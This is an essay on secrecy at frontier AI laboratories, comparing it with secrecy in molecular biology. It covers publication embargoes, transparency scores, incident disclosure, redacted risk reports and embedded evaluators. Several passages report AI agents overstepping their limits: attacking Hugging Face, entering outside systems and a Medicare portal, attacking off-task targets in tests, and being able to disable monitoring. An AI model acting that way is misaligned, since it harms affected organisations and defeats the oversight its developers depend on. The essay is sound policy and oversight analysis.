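
Google's researchers published the most important idea behind these models, the transformer, in a paper that anyone could read. GPT and most later language models depend on this design. Google was slow to make money from it, as Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* points out, and OpenAI did so sooner.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Some papers on generative AI now faced a six-month embargo if the company considered them strategically important. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the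 GPT Models* reports that one researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the wider research community. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that the company acknowledged changing its policy. The two sides therefore disagree more about how the change affected research than about whether the rules changed.

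The best-known survey of biologists asked only about delays longer than six months, so a delay of exactly six months would not have counted. That is still at least twice as long as most company sponsors allowed themselves to review a university's results. A six-month delay also matters more in AI, where a new model can overtake the old ones within that time. By the time an AI researcher reads about a technique, its inventors may have already replaced it, whereas a biologist can usually still work on a new gene after reading about it six months late.

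Some papers never came out. The scientists said that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's Gemini models compared badly with competitors' models, and some on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. ITdaily reports that the company wanted to avoid appearing hostile. These cases are more like the attempt to stop the Synthroid paper than a delay for a patent. Readers eventually learn of an embargoed technique, but someone choosing between two models will not know that an unflattering comparison is missing.

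The scientists' accounts are good evidence of what the rules were, since seven people described them and the company did not deny that they had changed. They are weaker evidence of how much research the rules affected, because people whose papers a manager has rejected have more reason than most to talk to a reporter. The accounts do not establish what share of DeepMind's papers the company delayed or blocked.

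Many of the scientists wanted the credit that publication brings. "If you’re not allowed to publish, that’s a career killer for a researcher," one told the newspaper. In the surveys, university biologists who withheld results were often protecting their own priority. Scientists at DeepMind wanted to publish to establish priority, but their employer held them back.

Cetus let its scientists publish partly because recruits valued that freedom, so one might expect DeepMind to lose staff over its tighter publication rules. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 AI researchers and engineers at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of those companies' research hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%. Worldwide, it went from hiring about 12 people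 for each one who left to hiring about two. Zeki's founder noted that the decline coincided with the tighter rules.

It also coincided with very large pay offers from competitors. Current and former staff gave Nolan several other reasons for the departures, including low morale and the chance to get shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. Most of the researchers who left over the past year went to companies with commercial secrets of their own (25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI), which also counts against publication as the main cause. Freedom to publish may still have influenced some people, especially those who left to start companies. But a laboratory that can make its early employees rich seems to have less need to let them publish than Cetus did.

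### What companies disclose about their models

Companies also describe their work outside research papers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores what companies disclose about their main AI models on 100 indicators, such as where the training data came from, how much computing power the company used and how it handles misuse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the latest edition, covered 13 companies. Their average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023.

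The drop of 17 points exaggerates how much companies changed. The researchers rewrote the indicators for 2025 and made several of them harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), so a company could have published exactly what it did the year before and received a lower score. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). Without those four the average would have been

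(13 × 40.69 − 86) ÷ 9 ≈ 49.

The newcomers therefore account for about eight of the 17 points. Some of the rest may come from the stricter indicators, and some from other companies dropping out of the index.

Other parts of the index are better evidence that companies became less open. The share of companies that agreed to submit a transparency report when the researchers approached them fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used in training but did not do so in 2025, an omission that new indicators cannot explain. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, while Google's, Anthropic's and Amazon's fell by six or less. The falls might have been more even if stricter indicators had been the only cause.

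Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored zero in the category for basic information about the model, which includes its size and design. By then, nearly half of the companies assessed did not disclose the details that OpenAI had left out of its GPT-4 report in 2023.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Like the next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, it sells mainly to other businesses. These companies have a commercial reason to be open, because a bank or hospital may want to know what data went into a model before it signs a contract, while a consumer using a chatbot is less likely to ask. IBM's score suggests that a large company can disclose this much, though IBM is not competing to build the most capable general model and may have less to lose.

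Copyright gives AI companies a further reason for secrecy about training data. Companies trained many models on books and websites without the owners' permission, and Anthropic settled one lawsuit over this for $1.5 billion. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, argue that developers stopped describing their data partly to gain a competitive advantage and partly to avoid liability. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but as of March 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues could find none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They judged four of the five summaries they found to be adequate, including some from small open-source teams, so a lack of staff probably doesn't explain the missing ones. Biologists who used patented research tools without a licence had a similar but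 weaker motive to keep quiet about it.

Companies that give away their model weights can also be secretive. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its Llama model with approved researchers, and that July it let anyone download those of Llama 2. Companies such as Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek also released open-weight models. In 2026 Meta followed Llama with a closed model, Muse Spark, and then released Muse Glimmer with open weights. Björkegren notes that even an open-weight developer usually keeps its training data and code to itself. This is like sharing a plasmid freely without explaining how it was made. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek all scored in the bottom half of the transparency index.

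### Industry papers at AI conferences

Two studies have found a decline in industry's share of papers at the large conferences where AI researchers present most of their work, as one might expect if companies were publishing less.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman et al., 2026) used language models to classify 56,800 papers from five leading conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share of empirical papers with at least one industry author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then declined notably. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funders named in papers' acknowledgements. At ten conferences, the share of papers with industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

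The two studies support each other to some extent, because they measured industry involvement in different ways. But their samples share four conferences, so they partly count the same papers. Acknowledgements also miss a good deal of company research, since a scientist whose employer pays for everything may not think to name it as a funder.

A smaller share does not have to mean fewer papers. The five conferences in the study by Coakley and colleagues grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, an average of about 26% a year. Suppose that the ten conferences in the other study published 1,000 papers in 2020 and grew at the same rate. They would have published about 1,585 in 2022. Industry-funded papers would have gone from

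11% of 1,000 = 110 to 9% of 1,585 ≈ 143,

an increase of 30%. Companies may simply have increased their output more slowly than universities did.

The decline in industry funding also began too early for the best-known acts of secrecy to have caused it. The data end in 2022, before the GPT-4 report and well before the Financial Times described DeepMind's embargo. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest cost-cutting during the pandemic as a possible cause.

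Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have moved from conferences to preprints, which authors post online without waiting for reviewers. A conference can take months to accept a paper, and a company that is about to release a model wants its report out the same day. Suppose a company writes 100 papers a year and sends 60 to conferences. If it starts posting 20 of those 60 only as preprints, its conference papers fall by a third even though it has withheld nothing. The reports on Llama and GPT-4 both bypassed conferences. A well-known company also doesn't need a conference to attract readers. Gnewuch and Ruas found that researchers were citing industry-funded papers more as those papers' share declined.

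However, the move to preprints can make secrecy easier. A reviewer can insist on a missing detail before a conference accepts a paper, but nobody has that power over a document on a company's own website. The GPT-4 report was released outside the conference system and also withheld information. Measuring these two changes separately would require counting everything the frontier laboratories release, wherever it appears, and recording what each document leaves out. Both studies also treat industry as a single group, so the totals would hardly change if one frontier laboratory stopped publishing while a hundred other companies carried on.

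Across the conferences as a whole, Coakley and colleagues found that the share of empirical papers that shared their code and used data others could obtain rose from 11% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. These figures may overstate openness, because the classification counted a link to code without checking whether the link worked or the code was complete. The increase is still very large, and it began before conferences asked authors to fill in checklists about sharing code and data.

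Papers with industry authors were usually less well documented than papers from universities before 2018, but usually better documented from 2018 on. Coakley and colleagues plausibly suggest that this is because companies now send to conferences mainly the research they do not mind giving away. If so, published papers could become steadily more open while companies withheld more of their valuable work. Counts of papers by biologists with company ties also missed any work that was kept unpublished.

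### Hundreds of proofs from an unreleased model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. They claim answers to hundreds of open problems, some famous. OpenAI posted the manuscripts in a public online repository, so neither of the conference studies would have counted them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts or the model's name.

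OpenAI did disclose much else. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, it released summaries of the model's reasoning for 10 of the 372 groups of results, and versions of many of the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI also promised to keep earlier versions public when it corrected a paper. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that several papers were withdrawn or amended within days.

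Mathematics is unusually well suited to this kind of partial openness because other people can check a proof and build on it without using the model that wrote it. A biologist who doubts a result may need the plasmid to repeat the experiment. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that a result the company published in May 2026, also from an unreleased model, had already led to further work. Judged by what others can check and build on, OpenAI has withheld less than Heyneker did when he described a protein without its DNA sequence.

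Checking may still be slow. Information Age quotes a mathematician who found one of the papers so hard to follow that, as an editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". A computer can confirm that a Lean proof is valid, but that check does not make the idea behind the proof clearer, and some of the papers have no Lean version.

The secrecy does more to protect OpenAI's claims about the model. The company says that most results followed one fixed procedure and used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Without the prompts, an outsider cannot judge how much help the model received from people who already knew the subject. OpenAI said it had posed about 4,000 problems. That is more information than it gave in August, when it released ten earlier results and, as Willison (2026) noted at the time, did not say how many problems the model had failed to solve.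 The new figure does not give a success rate either, because the unpublished problems include an unknown mixture of failures and solutions that OpenAI thought too minor to release.

In September, a month before the release, OpenAI had announced that its model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, but it did not name them. Galileo's anagram also let him claim a discovery before he revealed it, but it committed him to a particular finding, whereas OpenAI's announcement committed the company to nothing that mathematicians could check. Anyone working on an open problem had to wonder whether the company had already solved it.

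Competition for priority was plainly involved. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems, which carry $1 million rewards, only after hearing that Anthropic had solved at least one. When OpenAI then published a solution, an academic who worked with an Anthropic researcher suggested that the model might have drawn on his unpublished work. OpenAI denies it. Justified or not, the suspicion could make mathematicians more guarded about unfinished work, as the fear of being beaten to publication did among biologists. For the companies, priority is harder to separate from money, because proving a famous theorem advertises the model, and OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public.

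### The five forms of secrecy in each field

The comparison below draws on evidence mostly about people at universities for biology, but mostly about companies for AI.

| Form of secrecy | Molecular biology | Frontier AI laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Silence about ongoing work | Most experimental biologists were already guarded in 1966, and more were in 1998 | OpenAI announced over 100 solved problems in September 2026 without naming them |
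| Delay | About a fifth of life scientists had delayed a result by more than six months in the three years before 1994–95 | DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on some strategic papers |
| Incomplete papers | Company scientists sometimes left out the most useful detail, such as a DNA sequence | The GPT-4 report omitted the model's size, data and training method; six of 13 companies in the index gave no basic information about their models |
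| Refused materials | Academics refused about one request in ten from geneticists in the survey of 2000 | OpenAI and others keep the weights of their main models closed; Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have released weights but disclose little else |
| Results never published | A few per cent of academics had dropped a result for commercial reasons, and some sponsors tried to suppress findings | DeepMind scientists say the company blocked papers that made Gemini look weak |

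Frontier laboratories appear more secretive than university biologists in the last three rows. Leaving out the method or refusing a material was a departure from normal practice for a biologist, but is normal for a frontier laboratory with a closed model. The rows on silence and delay are harder to judge because the biological figures come from surveys of thousands of people, while the AI entries are single cases.

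The comparison is also unfair to the AI companies because it sets them against university biologists. Genentech and Cetus would be better counterparts, but no survey measured how often their scientists withheld anything. The surveyed biologists are better compared with university AI researchers, who have become more open, judging by evidence from conferences.

### How the incentives differ

Biotechnology companies such as Genentech could publish because patents protected their inventions afterwards. If a competitor copied a patented drug, the patent owner could buy the copy and test it. An AI company that patented a training method would have trouble detecting infringement, because a rival would use the method on its own computers and sell only access to the finished model. The patent would also disclose the method to everyone. Cohen and Walsh found that patent owners in biology had similar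 trouble detecting infringement by academic laboratories.

AI companies therefore have more reason than drug companies to rely on trade secrets and keep their methods out of print. Only a count of what they patent and what they keep secret could show how strongly they respond to this incentive. Trade secrets in AI also leak when employees change jobs, so an embargo may protect an idea for less time than managers hope. At least 60% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to three competitors, and they took what they knew with them.

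When a colleague refused to send a plasmid, university biologists could often make another from the published description. Remaking an engineered mouse took much longer, but a university laboratory could still do it. AI researchers mostly cannot rebuild a frontier model this way, because it requires computing power, data and specialised staff that Gnewuch and Ruas describe as concentrated in a few large companies. Even if OpenAI had published every detail of GPT-4, hardly any university could have built it.

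Secrecy about methods and secrecy about weights harm different people. A full description of a training method would mainly help other companies that can afford to use it. A university needs model weights, because it can study and adapt a finished model at a small fraction of the cost of training one. The mouse study found that easier access to a material brought in scientists who had never used it before. Something similar seems to have happened after Meta released Llama, when other developers produced many variants. But no one has compared Llama with a similar model that stayed closed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

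Weights are also much easier to copy than a mouse. Geneticists who withheld something often cited the effort of producing it. A developer can post weights once for any number of people to download, and Meta counted nearly 350 million downloads of its Llama models by 2024. But it is hard to share weights with only a few people. When Meta offered the first Llama in February 2023, researchers and officials had to apply for the weights, much as a biologist might sign a material transfer agreement. Someone leaked them publicly within a week. A company that wants to keep control of a model may conclude that it cannot safely send the weights to anyone.

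Closed models are nevertheless more accessible than a plasmid in another laboratory's freezer. Most companies sell access over the internet, so a scientist can query a model without having its weights. Coakley and colleagues tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI this way while preparing their study of openness. But users depend on the company to maintain access. Sherwood News reports that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off two new models for everyone, days after releasing them, because the US government had ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. A researcher in the middle of an experiment with one of those models would have had to stop, but could have continued if the weights had been available to download.

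The cause of secrecy is easier to identify at DeepMind than in most of biology. Survey researchers had to infer from statistics whether a professor ignored a letter because of money or rivalry. DeepMind had a company policy, and people subject to it said its purpose was to protect Google's position against competitors. The cause is still unclear for the industry as a whole, because OpenAI cited safety as well as competition, and it stopped releasing its models' weights in the same years that the models became more profitable and more capable.

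This evidence does not show how common withholding is among AI researchers. The transparency index scores companies, the conference studies classify papers, and the Financial Times interviewed people who were willing to talk. None of them asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they had delayed a paper or refused a colleague's request in the past three years, as the Boston group asked biologists. A survey that did so would also need to include researchers at companies. The Boston group's faculty surveys covered only universities, which in AI would leave out nearly everyone who has trained a frontier model.

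## Whether secrecy at AI laboratories hides or contains risk

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some kinds of openness could make advanced AI more dangerous. He expected the near-term effects of openness to be mostly good, but he worried about a later race to build very powerful systems, in which a company could be only as cautious as its lead over its rivals allowed.

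A company that leads by six months can spend four months testing a model before using it and still be ahead. If a rival has used the company's published methods to cut the gap to three months, the company would lose its lead by running the same tests, and it may skip them. This reasoning applies to openness about code and scientific methods, but Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and a developer's goals was probably good in the long run as well.

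The argument depends on how the leader uses its time. If a company keeps its methods secret and spends the six months training a stronger model, it extends its lead without improving safety.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe studied misuse instead of races. They asked when publishing a result helps attackers more than defenders. That depends on whether attackers can use the result and would have learned it anyway, whether defenders can develop a remedy from it, and how easily the remedy reaches everyone who needs it. When someone finds a flaw in a web browser, the maker can usually fix it for most users fairly quickly, so security researchers often publish flaws after giving the maker some time. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against simply adopting that custom. If a paper explains how to generate convincing false news,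 for example, no software update can stop readers from believing that news.

Their test can produce different results for different facts about the same model. A working method for defeating a model's safeguards could help attackers immediately. A count of how often the model escaped from its test environment would help attackers very little but a regulator a good deal.

The main objection to secrecy is that only the company has the facts needed to apply such a test. In a 2024 open letter, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies held "substantial non-public information" about their systems' capabilities, protections and risks. According to Verdict, they warned that the companies had only "weak obligations" to share it with governments. The signatories were in a position to know that the information existed, but their letter was too general to show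 how alarming it was.

Both arguments could be right if companies withheld dangerous details from the public and told overseers everything. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how close companies came to doing this.

### Speaking about danger at Google DeepMind

The scientists claim that DeepMind held back papers unflattering to Gemini, according to a Sherwood News report citing the Financial Times. Their claim is evidence that DeepMind concealed research for commercial reasons, but a model that performs worse than a competitor's is not necessarily dangerous. The withheld work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models may have mattered more for safety, though it is unclear from the scientists' account whether those weaknesses were hazards or just poor performance.

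Some staff also say the company discourages them from talking about AI's potential harms. Glavcom's *Працівники Google заявили про заборону говорити про ризики ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of Washington Post reporting from November 2026, describes a clause in some of DeepMind's British contracts that forbids employees to disparage the company, even after they leave. The Post saw one contract and interviewed two current employees, who said the wording deterred people from discussing potential harms in public. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause. A former engineer who objected to Google's military work told the BBC that she was not allowed to criticise the company for the rest of her life, but she still criticised it.

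Dex Hunter-Torricke, a former member of DeepMind's communications staff, told TIME that he had "only told half the story" in his career promoting technology companies. He was describing several employers, and companies hire communications staff to present them favourably, so his remark does not show that DeepMind forbade anyone to mention a risk.

DeepMind has sometimes been quick to distance itself from alarming research. Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper* reports that the company objected to a headline linking it to a paper on how AI might wipe out humanity. Co-author Marcus Hutter worked at DeepMind, but the company said he had contributed only in his university post.

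DeepMind has still discussed extinction publicly. Fortune (2025) covered a DeepMind position paper on the danger to humanity from artificial general intelligence. In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, the company's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune (2026) that the chance of AI causing human extinction was "not zero". But an executive who discusses the general danger takes a much smaller risk than an engineer who publicly calls the company careless. The contract clause restricts criticism of the employer, and a warning about a particular hazard at DeepMind would probably include such criticism.

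### How long companies took to disclose incidents

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, exceeded the limits their developers had set. The best known is an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

| Incident | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
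| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July | Hugging Face already knew | Hugging Face 16 July; OpenAI 21 July |
| Claude models entered the systems of three organisations during tests | From April | – | – | 30 July |
| OpenAI models went beyond the limits of tests run by two outside partners | – | By the testing partners | – | 4 August |
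| Agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September | – |
| Agents used inside OpenAI could disable monitoring | – | – | – | Early October |

The dates for Hugging Face come from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and from the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), which also covers the monitoring failure. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July, and OpenAI (2026) announced its testing partners' findings. Dashes mark dates that these sources don't give.

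OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack ten days after the attack began and a day after tracing it to its own agents. Its monitoring had failed, but the dates do not suggest that it hid the attack once it knew.

The case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is harder to judge because it depends on when the developer noticed the access. The Australian government learned of it 84 days after it happened. If the developer noticed only in early September, the delay was mainly another failure of monitoring. If it noticed in June, it kept the government uninformed for most of that time. Either way, officials had no warning during those 84 days that they should check what the agent had seen.

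Fear of helping attackers is a weak reason for such a delay, because a developer can tell a system's owner privately and publish the technical details later, or never. Computer security researchers handle software flaws this way.

The table may also leave out most of the incidents. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing models without proper safeguards. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those cases. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the state had subpoenaed the company in September. According to the complaint, OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

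No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem and has worked constructively with the attorney general's office (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If the complaint is accurate, though, OpenAI withheld details of the incidents both from the public and from an official with legal power to demand them.

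### Models that stay inside the company

Companies usually publish a system card, their report on a model's capabilities and safeguards, when they release the model. A model that only employees use may do important work for months without a system card.

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about AI systems that could help develop other AI systems. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve such systems increasingly for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 gave clear answers: ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or other circumstances. The two counts may reflect slightly different questions, but the second supports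 the prediction less strongly.

Preserving a competitive advantage came up in 12 interviews as a reason to withhold a model, and having to share scarce computing power with customers came up in ten. Only six interviews included the worry that a public model would spread dangerous capabilities or let others copy them. Ten included a reason to release models, which is that companies need revenue and investment. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so these counts can't show how common each view is in the field. But the people interviewed, who included researchers at the frontier companies, expected business reasons to matter more than safety.

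The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That figure reflects their enthusiasm more than the company's pace, which had only about doubled according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

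METR, an outside organization, tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first report on the risks from AI agents inside companies. It could read the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked, and it gave each company a private report. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR would publish, but they had no control over METR's conclusions.

### Two versions of Anthropic's risk report

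METR also read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 report on the risks from its models. This allows an unusually direct comparison of what a company told the public and what it told an evaluator.

In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that it was "plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a 1.97-fold acceleration from one of the private figures.

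According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic was right that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's overall judgement that the public version "understates the level of acceleration". The public statement was not plainly false, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out Anthropic's own doubt, which readers could not have known about if METR had not seen the private version.

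METR then made its own estimate, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and holding about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

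Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company used this right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, which makes the conclusion hard to check. The estimate is also sensitive to the choice of analysis. METR's estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. When METR included models from other developers, it got 1.4.

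Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he explained them by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse.

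The second reason is Bostrom's argument, which is plausible here because a competitor could use a description of what had sped up Anthropic's research. But that description would also be worth a lot of money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. As with OpenAI's report on GPT-4, readers cannot tell which reason decided a doubtful case.

METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A reader who doubts METR's judgement therefore knows that much of the supporting evidence is missing, but not what it is. Outsiders usually had less information when the RAC closed a session on a company's bacteria.

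### The limits on GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI withheld capabilities as well as information when it began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company had classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks, and Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities.

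Overseers could see more. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the model with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. Astra attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. The Next Web reported these results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* on 28 September, 25 days after the release began.

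This arrangement comes close to satisfying both sides of the argument. The public could not use the dangerous features, but an expert body with no product to sell could examine them, and its unflattering result was made public. But AISI had this access because OpenAI chose to give it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with AISI and its American counterpart as voluntary. OpenAI has also let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4.

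Restricted release can also give defenders a head start. The Vanguard USA reports that OpenAI opened a related model, GPT-6 Cyber, to approved customers after it had found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. This is a favourable case by Shevlane and Dafoe's test, because the browser's maker can fix the flaws and send the fix to users. But OpenAI chooses who counts as a defender, and a security researcher without approval can neither use the model nor check the company's claims about it.

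### What the law makes developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and a report on each new frontier model they release. They must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The summary does not go to the public, but it covers models that may have no system card.

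New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has a similar purpose. The European Union's AI Act sets duties for developers of the most capable models, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to meet them.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports of serious incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The European Commission's AI Office |
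| Deadline | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | "Without undue delay"; the code sets five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Protection of trade secrets | Developers may redact what they publish; incident reports are exempt from public records requests | Developers may redact what they publish | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential; the code lets developers leave sensitive details out of published summaries |

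California's definition of a reportable incident is narrow. Most of it concerns deaths, injuries or an actual catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside tests designed to provoke this, and only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that injured nobody might not qualify.

The deadlines would also have done little for the Australian government. They begin when the developer discovers or confirms an incident, so a developer that monitors its agents badly gets more time. They also concern reports to regulators, so the owner of a portal that an agent has entered has to rely on other laws, such as those on data breaches, or on the developer's goodwill.

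The exemption from public records requests resembles the protection that Whale, Eli Lilly's patent counsel, asked Congress to give biotechnology companies in 1977. For published documents, California lets the developer decide first what is a trade secret, although it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. The NIH's 2001 rule on gene therapy reports left that decision to the agency. Under California's law, a developer that redacts too much faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but only if the attorney general finds out and sues.

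### What became of the pledges on embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes outside audits or evaluations.

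Anthropic acted first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of how its models are built.

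These terms look much better than those of the assessment METR finished two weeks later, for which Anthropic could redact anything not already public. They will be better in practice if METR could now publish the evidence it had to leave out of that assessment. It may not be able to if Anthropic reads "details of how its models are built" broadly. But METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, which should discourage Anthropic from interpreting the categories too broadly.

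Other evaluators get less access than METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. At the lowest level, groups such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic has also appointed the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic pays for Accenture's work and already runs a joint business group with it. Several evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they have other significant business.

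On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of "deep access" to internal models and systems. Their terms vary, but they fall well short of what Altman had promised:

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than METR had proposed.
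- Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, to study whether models work against their developers' intentions and whether anyone would notice.
- Transluce will spend six weeks checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

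Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no agreed standards yet, that it expected to deepen these relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to other employees.

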